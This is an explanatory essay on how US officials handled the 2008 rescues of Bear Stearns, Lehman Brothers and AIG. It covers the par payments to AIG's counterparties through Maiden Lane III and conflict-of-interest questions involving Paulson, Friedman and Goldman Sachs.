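# The costs of managing crises through insider networks: favoritism, groupthink and lost legitimacy

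## Who decided which firms to rescue in 2008?

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 was the worst in the United States since the Great Depression. It grew out of losses on home mortgages, which banks and insurers had bought, repackaged and insured on a huge scale. In 2008 several of the largest firms ran short of cash, and a handful of federal officials had to decide, often over a weekend, which ones to save and on what terms. They worked closely with the heads of the big Wall Street banks, many of whom they already knew. An insider network is a group of officials and industry executives who already know one another and turn to one another first in a crisis. Critics say that the network of 2008 favored its own members and made bad decisions, and that the government lost the public's trust as a result. The officials reply that they prevented a collapse by acting quickly with people they trusted.

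### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

Bear Stearns, an investment bank, was the first firm to need saving, after its lenders stopped lending to it in March 2008. On Friday, March 14, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), one of the US central bank's twelve regional banks, gave it a loan to stay open over the weekend. By Sunday, JPMorgan Chase, a much larger bank, had agreed to buy it with officials' help. To make the purchase possible, the Federal Reserve lent $28.82 billion to a new company that bought $29.97 billion of Bear's assets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). JPMorgan lent the remaining $1 billion or so and would lose that money first, while the public would bear any further loss.

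Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, came next. By Thursday, September 11, officials could see that it would soon be unable to pay its debts, and on Friday evening they summoned twelve bank chiefs to the New York Fed. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), written for the court that handled Lehman's bankruptcy, names Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, John Mack of Morgan Stanley, Vikram Pandit of Citigroup and Robert Wolf of UBS among them. Goldman Sachs was there too, according to Fortune's *Three days that shook the world* (2008). Lehman was not at the opening meeting, and neither were Bank of America and Barclays, which were both thinking of buying it.

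Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told the bankers, "Not one penny will come from the Government." He had in mind the 1998 rescue of a failing hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, when fourteen banks and securities firms met at the New York Fed and put in $3.6 billion of their own money. According to *Too Big to Fail*, by the New York Fed's general counsel, Baxter (2010), the government gave the bankers two jobs this time. They were to finance the Lehman assets that no buyer would want and prepare for a bankruptcy in case the sale failed. The bankers agreed to finance about $30 billion of assets, but the sale failed because British rules required a shareholder vote before Barclays could guarantee Lehman's trades, and Lehman did not have the weeks that a vote would take. It filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, September 15.

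### How AIG ran out of cash

American International Group (AIG) was an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets. Much of its trouble came from a subsidiary that sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the bond fails. AIG's counterparties, the other parties to these contracts, were mostly banks that had bought its swaps. The contracts also exposed AIG to collateral calls, which are demands to hand over more cash or securities as collateral, when the insured assets lost value or when rating agencies downgraded either those assets or AIG itself.

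A hypothetical example shows how this can ruin a seller. A bank owns a mortgage bond with a face value, or par, of $100, and buys a swap on it. The bond's market price falls to $60. The bond has not defaulted, but the bank can now demand $40 in cash collateral from the seller to bring its total to $100. The seller can find only $30, so it has broken its contract, even though every homeowner behind the bond may still be paying. If somebody else supplies the missing $10, the bank gets par. If the bank settles for $4 instead, it ends up with $94 and has taken a $6 haircut, meaning it has accepted less than the full amount owed.

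AIG had sold swaps on mortgage-linked and other securities with a face value of $372 billion as of September 30, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report Pursuant to Section 129 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act* (2008). By early November it had posted, or agreed to post, $37.3 billion in collateral on them. AIG also needed cash because its insurance companies had lent out securities in exchange for cash and invested it in mortgage bonds, and the borrowers now wanted their cash back.

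The fullest hour-by-hour account of the rescue is *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created to review the bailouts. On Sunday, September 14, AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, asked for a $40 billion loan. Timothy Geithner, the president of the New York Fed, told him to look to private lenders. The most senior officials gave AIG their full attention only after Lehman filed for bankruptcy that night. On Monday Geithner asked Lloyd Blankfein, the head of Goldman Sachs, to put together a team, and bankers from Goldman and JPMorgan worked on a private loan of $75 billion. That afternoon three rating agencies downgraded AIG, which set off $20 billion in collateral calls and other payments. By Tuesday morning JPMorgan had pulled out.

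Paulson, Geithner and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, made the decision on a conference call that morning. They judged that a bankruptcy would do far more harm than a loan. The Federal Reserve Board then voted 5–0 to lend. The New York Fed adopted the bankers' terms, added $10 billion as a cushion and offered AIG an $85 billion loan in return for the government's right to a 79.9 percent stake. AIG's board accepted that evening.

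On October 3 Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion fund under the Treasury's control. On November 10 officials reworked the AIG rescue. The Treasury put in $40 billion from TARP, and the Federal Reserve cut its credit line to AIG from $85 billion to $60 billion and agreed to finance two new companies. One of them, Maiden Lane III, bought the securities that AIG had insured, in a deal that left the banks AIG had insured with the securities' full face value. Federal commitments to AIG peaked at about $182.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*. The Federal Reserve got all its loans back, and the assistance ended in 2013.

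### Who had the power to do what

Paulson led the talks over Lehman, but before October 3 his department had little if any legal authority to give money to Lehman or AIG. That authority belonged to the Federal Reserve. Bernanke's Board in Washington could authorize an emergency loan, and Geithner's bank in New York would judge the collateral and make the loan. Sheila Bair chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits and takes over failed banks. It had no power to lend to an investment bank or an insurance group, so she had a larger role once the trouble reached the large deposit-taking banks later in the autumn.

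Other agencies supervised the failing firms but had no money to lend them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversaw Lehman, the Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw AIG's parent company, and state regulators oversaw AIG's American insurance businesses. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve spoke with the thrift office during the crisis, but the Congressional Oversight Panel found that they used the calls to update it on what they were doing and did not ask for its opinion of AIG.

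Officials without legal authority over a rescue could also shape the decision. The economist Ball (2016) concluded in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* that Paulson was mainly responsible for the decision to let Lehman fail, although the law gave that decision to the Federal Reserve alone. Baxter credits the Federal Reserve's policy choices to Bernanke, the Board and Geithner, but he also testified that Paulson opened the Friday meeting by ruling out public money. That testimony fits Ball's conclusion better than it fits the formal chain of command.

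### Why the law left so much to discretion

The Federal Reserve normally lends to banks. Its power to lend to other firms came from Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in July 1932. Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers* lists the conditions for such a loan: circumstances must be "unusual and exigent", at least five Board members must vote for it, and the borrower must post acceptable collateral and be unable to get adequate credit elsewhere.

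All of these conditions except the head count call for a judgment, which was left to the Federal Reserve. The statute required only that a loan be "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional bank making it. Ball points out that nobody has defined the phrase precisely. The Board's general counsel took it to mean being "pretty confident" of repayment.

The Federal Reserve had little precedent to follow either. Between 1932 and 1936 it made 123 loans under the section, worth about $1.5 million in all, the largest for $300,000. It made no more until Bear Stearns. In 1991 Congress widened the range of collateral that the Federal Reserve could take. The Congressional Oversight Panel doubted that anyone had standing to sue over the AIG loan. A plaintiff with standing would probably have had to show that the Federal Reserve had acted in a "grossly arbitrary or capricious" way, the test that judges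 had applied to its other decisions.

Lehman and AIG show how much discretion officials had. Baxter says AIG was rescued and Lehman was not because AIG could pledge sound insurance businesses, while Lehman had too little collateral to secure the open-ended guarantee that its sale required. Ball disputes this. He found no sign in the records that officials had examined whether Lehman's collateral was adequate. By his estimate, Lehman needed about $88 billion to keep going for weeks or months, and it held at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Federal Reserve lending program accepted. He admits that the $88 billion is speculative. But when the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, asked Bernanke how large Lehman's shortfall was in dollars, he did not give a figure. Ball also thinks AIG's collateral may have been worth less than its loan,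 because it consisted of shares in insurance companies that did not trade on any market and were very hard to value.

The statute said that the Board "may" lend, but not which firms should get loans or on what terms. The Panel argues that the Federal Reserve could have offered AIG a short loan to buy time for negotiation, or made its help depend on concessions from creditors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, the central bank gave specially tailored aid to four firms: AIG, Bear Stearns, Citigroup and Bank of America. Because the law gave officials so little guidance in choosing, it mattered a great deal whose advice they took.

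### The case for calling people they knew

The officials' best argument for relying on insiders is that they had little time. They wanted an answer on Lehman before Asian markets opened on Sunday night, New York time. The estimated cost of saving AIG rose from $20 billion to $85 billion within days. GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011) reports that officials told Congress's auditors their goal was to avert a disorderly failure of AIG that would endanger the whole financial system. A banker who already takes the Treasury Secretary's calls can start work within the hour, while public hearings and competing bids could not have been completed in time.

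They also needed people who would speak frankly to them and keep the discussions secret. A rumor of trouble can make a firm that relies on short-term loans fail, because lenders who hear it may pull their money. To limit leaks, the New York Fed's draft plan for the Lehman weekend gave the bankers two hours' notice at most. A few weeks earlier, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, regulators had realized that they did not know who Lehman's derivatives counterparties were, or how much it would owe them and when. (Derivatives are contracts, such as credit default swaps, whose value depends on some other asset.) New York Fed officials feared that asking Lehman for the contracts would send a "huge negative signal". So the plan was for Geithner to ask Gerald Corrigan, a Goldman Sachs executive who had once run the New York Fed, to form an industry group that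 would advise on what information to collect. Lehman failed before the plan could make a difference.

The bankers also offered expertise. The New York Fed supervised neither Lehman nor AIG, and few people outside the large banks could value the two firms' assets in two days. The bankers who studied Lehman's books that weekend had real doubts about its property holdings, and they could commit their own firms' money based on their judgment. On AIG, the bankers' draft gave the New York Fed a ready-made contract on the morning it needed one.

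These are good reasons to consult insiders, but weaker reasons to hear from so few other people, and the insiders' advice was not always reliable. Over the Lehman weekend, two of the chief executives assured New York Fed officials that the private sector would take care of AIG, which it did not. When officials called in JPMorgan on Sunday night to discuss AIG, AIG asked to join the talks and learned that it was not invited. The Congressional Oversight Panel adds that officials were partly responsible for the shortage of time, because they left AIG to find its own funding while they worked on Lehman. Geithner told the Panel that he had never given the private talks much chance of success, which, if true, was a reason to prepare a public alternative sooner.

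### Three different charges

Critics of the rescues often fail to separate favoritism from other complaints. Favoritism means treating a firm better because of its ties to officials rather than its condition or its importance to the economy. Contact with officials does not by itself prove favoritism. By his own account, Paulson discussed possible deals with Lehman's chief executive almost fifty times between March and September, and Lehman still went bankrupt. To show favoritism, a critic has to compare firms that were in similar condition but had different ties to officials.

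Officials who owe no one any favors can still judge poorly because they share the same assumptions and overlook the same option. Officials described their decision on AIG as a "binary choice" between bankruptcy and a full rescue, but the Congressional Oversight Panel rejects that description because it thinks they had other options. That objection does not depend on whether the officials had ties to bankers. Conversely, officials might save a firm out of friendship, and the economy might still need that firm saved.

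Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that decision-makers have the right to decide and follow fair procedures. An impartial and correct decision can still damage it if people see only that bankers and bank regulators met in private and that public money then flowed to banks. The Panel wrote that the overlapping roles of the firms around AIG created a "perception" of quiet help for insiders. This is evidence about public trust, but it does not show whether the overlapping roles changed what anyone received. A favor that stayed secret would not have reduced trust in the government.

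## Why were AIG's trading partners paid in full?

In November 2008 sixteen banks that had bought credit default swaps from AIG received 100 cents on the dollar for most of the securities that AIG had insured. About three quarters of the money came from the New York Fed. A year later Darrell Issa, the senior Republican on the House oversight committee, called this a "backdoor bailout" in the committee's *SIGTARP Report Confirms Back-Door Bailout for Counterparties* (2009). The Federal Reserve rejected suggestions that it had mishandled the rescue, according to Central Banking's *Fed counters criticisms of AIG rescue*. Auditors have since established fairly precisely how much money moved and where it came from. The charge of favoritism depends on what officials were trying to do, which is harder to determine.

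### How Maiden Lane III worked

The September loan kept AIG out of bankruptcy but did not stop the collateral calls. According to GAO, most of the pressure came from about 140 swaps on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) with a face value of $71.5 billion. CDOs are securities that pay out of a pool of mortgage bonds and other debts. AIG borrowed much of the cash for the calls from the New York Fed, and by October 22 it had drawn $72.3 billion of its $85 billion credit line.

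AIG spent October trying to persuade the banks to cancel the swaps in return for a cash payment. It failed, and the Congressional Oversight Panel heard that some banks preferred to keep their swaps and go on collecting collateral. Late in the month the New York Fed took over the talks. It had until November 10, when AIG was going to report a large quarterly loss. Unless the rating agencies saw a plan, officials expected another downgrade, which would bring more collateral calls.

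The plan was for Maiden Lane III to buy the CDOs from the banks so that the swaps could end. It worked like this:

1. The New York Fed lent Maiden Lane III $24.3 billion.
2. AIG put in $5 billion, which would absorb the first losses. AIG borrowed this money from the New York Fed too.
3. Maiden Lane III bought the CDOs at their estimated market value, and the banks received about $27.1 billion.
4. The banks kept $35 billion of collateral that AIG had already given them.
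5. In return, the banks cancelled the swaps.

The $27.1 billion and the $35 billion add up to $62.1 billion, the par value of the CDOs. So defenders of the deal are right that Maiden Lane III paid only a market price, but the banks still received par, as critics say.

GAO found that AIG paid about $14.8 billion of the collateral from its own funds and $20.2 billion from the New York Fed's credit line. Adding the $27.1 billion from Maiden Lane III brings the New York Fed's share to $47.3 billion, or 76 percent of what the banks received.

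The Congressional Oversight Panel published the figures for each bank. The last column below adds what a 2 percent haircut would have cost.

| Bank ($ billions) | Collateral before September 16 | Collateral from September 16 to November 9 | Paid by Maiden Lane III | Total | 2% of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale | 5.5 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 16.5 | 0.33 |
| Goldman Sachs | 5.9 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 14.0 | 0.28 |
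| Deutsche Bank | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 0.17 |
| Merrill Lynch | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 0.12 |
| Calyon | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 0.09 |
| UBS | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.08 |
| Ten others | 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 8.9 | 0.18 |
| All sixteen | 18.5 | 16.5 | 27.2 | 62.2 | 1.24 |

Goldman Sachs, for example, had bought swaps from AIG on CDOs with a par value of $14 billion. It collected $5.9 billion in collateral before the government stepped in and another $2.5 billion afterwards. Maiden Lane III then paid $5.6 billion for the CDOs, which brought Goldman's total to $14 billion, the full par value.

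In November 2009, the office of Neil Barofsky, the special inspector general for TARP (SIGTARP), audited the payments. His summary of the audit for Congress, *Statement of Neil Barofsky* (2010), put the market value of the CDOs at about 48 cents on the dollar. That figure seems not to fit, because $27.1 billion divided by $62.1 billion is only 44 cents.

The difference probably comes from surplus collateral. The New York Fed's *Maiden Lane Transactions* puts the CDOs' value at about $29.6 billion, or 48 percent of par, before a small deduction for income received before the closing. By then AIG had given the banks about $2.5 billion more collateral than the CDOs had lost in value, so Maiden Lane III paid $2.5 billion of the purchase price to AIG and the rest to the banks. On this reading, the CDOs were worth 48 cents on the dollar, and the banks received 44 cents on top of their collateral.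 Barofsky's figures for individual banks, 40 cents for Goldman and 66 cents for UBS, match the second calculation.

### What a haircut would have saved

UBS, a Swiss bank, said it would accept 2 percent less than par if all the other banks did the same. If they had agreed, the discount would have saved about $1.24 billion on $62.1 billion of CDOs. An adviser to the New York Fed had already estimated that the same discount on a slightly different set of CDOs would save $1.3 billion. GAO reports that the adviser also drew up a milder scenario that would save $1.1 billion and a much harsher one that would save $6.4 billion, or 9.6 percent of par.

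Even in the harshest scenario, haircuts would have left the banks with about 90 cents on the dollar. A billion dollars is still a lot to give up with so little effort, and officials had good arguments for asking the banks to take less. The banks were about to get cash for securities that hardly anyone wanted to buy. They would no longer have to worry about AIG failing and could release the reserves they had set aside against that risk. The deal would also end their disputes with AIG over how much collateral it owed, which on one count came to $4.3 billion.

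### The designs that officials rejected

BlackRock, one of the New York Fed's advisers, developed two other designs, and either might have given the banks less public money. In the first, the banks would have lent the new company part of the purchase money. If the CDOs lost more than AIG's $5 billion, the banks' loans would have taken losses before the New York Fed's. An adviser told GAO that negotiating this could have taken a year or longer, since the parties would have had to agree on a price for each CDO and on how to share losses. Officials rejected the idea without raising it with the banks, although they knew how badly AIG's own talks were going.

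Under the second design, the banks would have kept their CDOs, and a new company backed by the New York Fed would have replaced AIG as the seller of the swaps. The banks would have returned collateral, and the new company would have paid them par only if a CDO defaulted. The New York Fed's lawyers objected that the Federal Reserve had no power to issue an open-ended guarantee.

The Congressional Oversight Panel accepts that the obstacle was real but calls the attention officials gave to this design "wholly inadequate". It thinks the banks would probably have agreed, because a government-backed seller was much safer than AIG. It also suggests that TARP might have supplied the guarantee, an option officials seem to have discussed and dropped. The Panel's argument is reasonable, but it assumes that lawyers, the Treasury and sixteen banks could have settled a new legal structure within weeks,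 and the stronger criticism is that nobody tested whether they could.

### Two days of phone calls

That left a haircut as the only way to get the banks to share the cost. The Federal Reserve Board approved Maiden Lane III expecting the New York Fed to negotiate one, and some governors worried that paying par would look too generous. Board officials later told GAO that the Board had expected a haircut but had not required one.

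New York Fed officials say that on November 5 and 6 they telephoned the eight of the sixteen banks that mattered most to AIG's exposure. They usually started with the chief executive or another senior manager, explained the plan and asked for a discount. The banks had until the close of business on Friday, November 7, to make an offer. By their account, only UBS was willing to consider a discount.

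GAO interviewed fourteen of the sixteen banks and heard about a much smaller effort. Only five remembered any request for a discount:

- Two said that the New York Fed asked for one and implied that they might lose access to crisis aid or to its regular lending if they refused. New York Fed officials dispute this.
- Two said that it asked for their "best offer".
- One remembered only a brief mention.

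Soon afterwards the New York Fed went back to these banks and offered them par, with little or no explanation. One bank was still considering what discount to propose. Another said it would accept a 2 percent discount, and learned that it would get par instead. GAO does not name that bank, which may have been UBS.

The two accounts contradict each other on how many banks heard the request. GAO did not settle the matter, but it found that the New York Fed stopped seeking concessions before some of the banks had answered. *TARP Watchdog* (O'Hara, 2009) quotes SIGTARP's similar conclusion that there were only "limited efforts to negotiate concessions".

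On Friday evening the New York Fed's staff recommended giving up. According to Barofsky, the executives involved said Geithner "acquiesced". When SIGTARP asked whether they had received their "marching orders" from him to pay par, one official answered, "yes, absolutely." According to GAO, the vice chairman of the Federal Reserve Board also took part in the decision.

### The New York Fed's reasons

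Officials gave several reasons for not pushing the trading partners harder. Barofsky called their concerns valid but said that acting on all of them left the New York Fed with almost nothing to bargain with.

New York Fed officials told SIGTARP that treating all the banks alike was a "core value" of the institution. Barofsky replied that this gave each large bank a veto, because one refusal would cancel everyone else's discount. The banks were also in very different positions. GAO found that in late October some held less than half the collateral needed to cover the fall in their CDOs' value, while one held almost twice what it needed. In the adviser's worst scenario, one bank's CDOs would lose 75 percent of their value and another's only 1 percent. Payment at par was therefore worth far more to banks with bad CDOs and little collateral than to the others.

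Several banks told the Panel's staff that they neither knew nor cared what the others were getting. Officials say they had no time to negotiate sixteen separate deals, which is believable with four days left. It is less clear that they needed every bank to accept the same terms. Maiden Lane III did not buy about a sixth of the CDOs, and officials told GAO that they had done no formal analysis of how many it had to buy.

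The New York Fed supervised several of the banks, but its officials thought it wrong to use its regulatory power on AIG's behalf. Barofsky pointed out that a few weeks earlier the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had pressed nine of the largest financial institutions into accepting $125 billion of TARP money. Bernanke and Geithner did not take part in the AIG calls, and nobody brought the banks together to ask them all to accept less than full payment.

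The comparison has limits, because it is easier to persuade a bank to take money than to give it up. It is also troubling when a regulator pressures the banks it supervises in order to protect its own loan. But Geithner could have led a meeting with the banks, which would have been more forceful than a phone call from staff without being a threat.

**Contract rights.** The banks said that their contracts entitled them to full payment if the CDOs defaulted, and that they owed it to their shareholders not to accept less. Officials did not want to interfere with those rights. But a voluntary discount would not have broken the contracts, and in November 2008 the swaps entitled the banks to collateral as prices fell, not to full face value. If a CDO failed to repay its principal, AIG would not have had to cover the loss until the CDO matured, which could be years away. Maiden Lane III gave the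 banks the whole sum immediately in cash, which was better than AIG had promised.

The Panel does support the officials on one point. If AIG had paid the banks less than it owed without their consent, it would have defaulted on its other agreements with them, which could have caused the bankruptcy everyone was trying to avoid.

New York Fed officials did not make the obvious threat, which was to let AIG fail. They felt it would be unethical to threaten something they did not intend to do, and they doubted that anyone would believe them so soon after the September rescue. The Panel thinks they had more leverage than they realized, because investors were still worried about AIG. Insuring $10 million of AIG's debt against default cost about $2.4 million a year on September 16 and about $2.9 million a year on November 7. Some of the banks told GAO that they too had doubted whether AIG would keep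 its promises.

That evidence shows that the banks had something to fear, but a bluff might still have been unwise. If word of the threat had leaked, it could have started the run on AIG that officials had spent $85 billion to prevent. The better time to set conditions was September, before the New York Fed had committed itself.

The most persuasive reason for paying in full was that officials feared the rating agencies would see a forced discount as a sign that the government was backing away from AIG. Another downgrade like September's could easily have cost more than the $1.24 billion at stake with UBS's offer. The agencies had refused to tell officials what would satisfy them, so nobody could be sure the agencies would tolerate even a small voluntary discount.

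Officials had seen the deadline coming, which weakens this argument. By early October, Board staff had made avoiding a downgrade their priority and the New York Fed had hired advisers. Yet the New York Fed began asking for discounts only five days before AIG's results.

Two of the eight banks, Société Générale and Calyon, were French. Geithner testified that their regulator had told the New York Fed unequivocally that French law forbade them to accept less than par unless AIG was bankrupt. The New York Fed did no legal analysis of its own. But a French banking official later told GAO that a bank's legal liability would depend on the circumstances, especially on whether all the creditors took part. One French bank told GAO that its own research showed the law would not have been a factor.

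After SIGTARP published its audit, the French regulators told SIGTARP that they had not "slammed the door". They regarded the proposal as a violation of French law, but they thought an exception was possible and were willing to keep talking. They would have wanted open, high-level negotiations and probably a discount from every bank. This would have been difficult to arrange over one weekend, so their statement weakens the New York Fed's account of the law more than its account of the timing. Geithner testified that the French legal problem was not the deciding factor. Even without the two French banks, a 2 percent haircut would have saved about $830 million.

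Geithner also acknowledged that the approach had little chance of success. The Panel noted that relatively junior officials had handled the negotiations, and found it hard to avoid concluding that the New York Fed was "going through the motions". That seems fair, because although several of the reasons justify a modest haircut or even none, they do not explain why the New York Fed withdrew its request while banks were still working out their answers.

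### What the banks would have received in a bankruptcy

Whether full payment was generous depends on what the banks would have recovered if AIG had gone bankrupt. Bankruptcy normally stops creditors from collecting while a court decides who gets what, and creditors without collateral may recover very little. US law exempts swaps from this freeze. If AIG had filed for bankruptcy, the banks could have ended their swaps immediately and kept the collateral they held. They would have been unsecured creditors only for the amount the collateral did not cover.

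Suppose two banks each own a CDO with a par value of $100 and a market price of $40. The first has collected the full $60 in collateral, so if AIG goes bankrupt, it has $60 in cash and a CDO worth $40. The second has collected only $30, so it has $70 in all, plus a claim for the missing $30 that may be worth very little. Maiden Lane III would leave each bank with $100 in cash. This helps the second bank much more, but it also relieves the first of a CDO that is no longer insured and could lose more value.

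By November the banks as a group held $2.5 billion more collateral than their CDOs had lost, so on paper a bankruptcy that month would not have cost the group very much. The Panel warns that many banks would still have come up short. The collateral calculations used the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' prices, and a bank that had to sell in a hurry would have got less. But the Panel also thinks that some banks would have done better in a bankruptcy if they had held on to their CDOs until prices recovered.

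In September, when the New York Fed stepped in, the banks held only $18.5 billion of collateral. The CDOs in Maiden Lane III had lost about $32.5 billion by the end of October. If they had fallen that far in a September bankruptcy, the banks would have been about $14 billion short, and a rush to sell could have made the gap larger. The public loan covered most of that gap over the following weeks. So the September decision to lend without conditions probably did more for the banks than the November decision to pay par, and it also left them with little reason to compromise.

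Goldman Sachs maintains that an AIG bankruptcy would have cost it nothing significant. It held collateral from AIG and had bought protection against an AIG failure from other large financial institutions. Those contracts would have paid out if AIG had defaulted, but they would not have reimbursed Goldman for a discount that it accepted voluntarily. A 2 percent discount would therefore have cost it $280 million.

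This helps explain why Goldman would not give way. The Panel could not fully check the claim, however, because Goldman declined to identify the firms that had sold it protection, and those firms would have had to survive AIG's collapse to pay. The Panel also thought it "slightly disingenuous" for Goldman to call itself neutral about an event that could have damaged the whole financial system.

### Did the profit settle the argument?

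By its own final figures, the New York Fed made $6.65 billion on Maiden Lane III, lending $24.34 billion and receiving $30.99 billion. That gain includes $737 million in interest, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Sells Remaining Maiden Lane III Securities* (2012). AIG got back its $5 billion with interest, plus a third of the remaining profit.

The Federal Reserve also profited from its other AIG loans. It earned about $8.2 billion in interest and fees on the credit line and $2.8 billion from Maiden Lane II, a sister company that bought mortgage bonds from AIG's insurance subsidiaries, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Fed Sells Last of Crisis Investments in AIG; Total Gain $17.7 Billion*. In August 2012 the Treasury still had $24.2 billion invested in AIG and expected to recover more than that by selling its shares, according to ProgramBusiness' *Fed Reaped $6.6 Billion in Profits From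 Sale of AIG Mortgage Securities*.

Well before then, in January 2010, a Treasury spokesperson told reporters that the loan to Maiden Lane III was on track for full repayment and that taxpayers would be "made whole". Barofsky called this misleading. More than half of what the banks received was collateral. AIG had paid some of that collateral with the first New York Fed loan, then repaid part of that loan with TARP money. At the time the Treasury expected to lose more than $30 billion on its AIG investment. That forecast looks much too high given the later results, but Barofsky was right that the whole rescue could not be judged by one profitable loan.

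The profit is a good answer to the accusation that the public overpaid for the CDOs. Maiden Lane III bought them for about 48 cents on the dollar, and the batches it sold before the final auction brought in 56 cents. It also collected income while it held them. But the profit does not show that the banks would have refused a lower price. A lower price would have meant a smaller loan or a larger gain, and the public would have received most of the benefit.

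Giving up the recovery in CDO prices did not offset the banks' good treatment. If they had kept both the CDOs and the swaps, they would have had to return collateral to AIG as prices rose, and would have ended up at par anyway.

The public also took a risk, even though it later made a profit. In the adviser's worst scenario, the CDOs would have been worth about $27 billion, not much more than the loan. AIG's $5 billion would have absorbed the first losses, but AIG had borrowed that money from the New York Fed. The scenario did not come true, and officials deserve some credit for a design that could have withstood it, but they could still have asked the banks to carry more of the risk.

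### Intent or effect?

SIGTARP's audit concluded that the aid "effectively transferred tens of billions of dollars of cash" from the government to AIG's counterparties, as *Fed Flaws Cited in AIG Bailout Activity* (PropertyCasualty360, 2009) reports. Geithner and the New York Fed's general counsel deny that helping the counterparties was a relevant consideration. Barofsky did not accuse them of lying about their motives, but he argued that the transfer was not accidental, because they had fully expected AIG to use the first loan to pay the banks collateral.

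Some of the evidence looks as if officials indulged the banks. The New York Fed asked for discounts late, left the negotiations to staff, and dropped its request even though one large bank had named a figure. But officials who only wanted AIG's problem solved by Monday would have behaved much the same, because a billion dollars in savings looked small beside the cost of another downgrade. Barofsky, GAO and the Panel all criticize the talks, but none concludes that officials set out to enrich the banks.

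The list of recipients is also hard to reconcile with favoritism toward friends on Wall Street. About $40 billion of the $62 billion went to foreign banks, and Société Générale received the largest sum. Two of the banks say the New York Fed made veiled threats. If they are telling the truth, it at one point treated them more harshly than it has acknowledged. Because every bank received par, the payments cannot show that banks with friends at the New York Fed did better than banks without them.

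Officials may still have chosen to pay every bank in full to protect Goldman or another American bank, in which case the foreign banks benefited only because the same rule covered them. Nobody has produced a document or a witness to support this. If Goldman's account of its hedges is true, it would also be an odd bank to protect, because it needed the money less than banks that had collected less collateral and bought no protection of their own.

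## Did conflicts of interest shape who was rescued and on what terms?

The payments to AIG's trading partners are not enough to establish whether officials favored their friends. Better evidence would be that an official who stood to gain from a rescue helped arrange it, or that two firms in similar trouble got very different terms.

Someone has a conflict of interest when they make or advise on a decision they stand to gain from, whether or not the possible gain sways them. There were many such conflicts in the 2008 rescues, and investigators have documented most of them well. It is much harder to show that any of them changed what a firm received.

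### Paulson's calls to Goldman Sachs

Henry Paulson ran Goldman Sachs before he became Treasury Secretary in 2006. According to the New York Times's *Paulson's Calls to Goldman Tested Ethics* (2009), he sold all his Goldman holdings and promised to avoid substantive dealings with the firm's executives during his term unless he obtained an ethics waiver. His calendars show that he spoke with Lloyd Blankfein, his successor at Goldman, 26 times before he received a waiver.

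The New Republic quotes the newspaper's timeline for the week of the AIG rescue. Paulson took a call from Blankfein at 9:40 a.m. on Tuesday, September 16, the day the government announced the rescue. On Wednesday he called Blankfein at 9:10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m., received the waiver between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m., and then called Blankfein three more times that day. Channel 4's *Paulson and Goldman Sachs* dates the waiver to the day of the AIG decision, but the newspaper's more detailed timeline puts it a day later.

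Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Goldman Sachs CEO Lloyd Blankfein spoke 24 times between September 16 and 21, 2008, according to elEconomista. In the same six days, Paulson spoke 12 times with John Mack of Morgan Stanley, which was in a weaker position than Goldman, according to Shine's *Paulson caught in controversy over conversations with Goldman CEO*.

Paulson told Congress that he got a waiver because it would have been wrong to recuse himself, and that he had acted within his ethics guidelines. His spokeswoman said he needed to follow events such as the freeze in money market funds and to deal with a "crisis of confidence" in the remaining investment banks. A Goldman spokesman told the Times that Blankfein had talked to Paulson about Lehman's London operations and the money markets, elEconomista reported.

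These explanations are plausible, and a calendar does not show what was discussed. But the explanations also suggest that the calls were substantive, and if the calls before Wednesday afternoon covered the same subjects, Paulson broke his promise.

The calls are good evidence that Goldman had better access to Treasury Secretary Paulson than its closest rival did, but they do not show that it got a better deal. Paulson had no Goldman shares left to protect. He took part in the decision to save AIG, which owed Goldman billions, but only the Federal Reserve could make the loan, and Bernanke and Geithner, who had never worked at Goldman, came to the same view. In October, when Paulson had TARP money to invest, Goldman got $10 billion on the same terms as the other large banks.

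### The chairman who owned Goldman stock

Stephen Friedman's financial interest was more direct. He chaired the New York Fed's board while he was a director, shareholder and former chairman of Goldman. GAO's *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011) explains how this came about. Member banks elect six of each regional Reserve Bank's nine directors, and the Federal Reserve Board appoints the other three to represent the public. Friedman was one of these three, who may not be directors or shareholders of a bank holding company. He was eligible when he joined in January 2008 because Goldman was then an investment bank outside the Federal Reserve's supervision. He lost that eligibility when Goldman became a bank holding company on September 21.

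The New York Fed asked for a waiver in October 2008 without consulting its full board. The board already had one vacancy, and the bank did not want to look for a new chairman in the middle of the crisis. By late November it also expected to lose Geithner to the Treasury, and the chairman would lead the search for Geithner's successor. When Friedman asked about the request in December, the New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, told him to treat the eligibility rules as suspended until the Federal Reserve Board decided. The Federal Reserve Board granted a one-year waiver on January 21, 2009.

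While the waiver request was pending, Friedman bought 37,300 more Goldman shares. By May they had gained $1.7 million, according to the Wall Street Journal's *New York Fed Chairman's Ties to Goldman Raise Questions* (2009). GAO, which drew partly on information from Friedman's lawyer, reports that he bought stock through an automatic purchase plan. The New York Fed did not know about the plan, and the Board did not know about the purchases when it granted the waiver.

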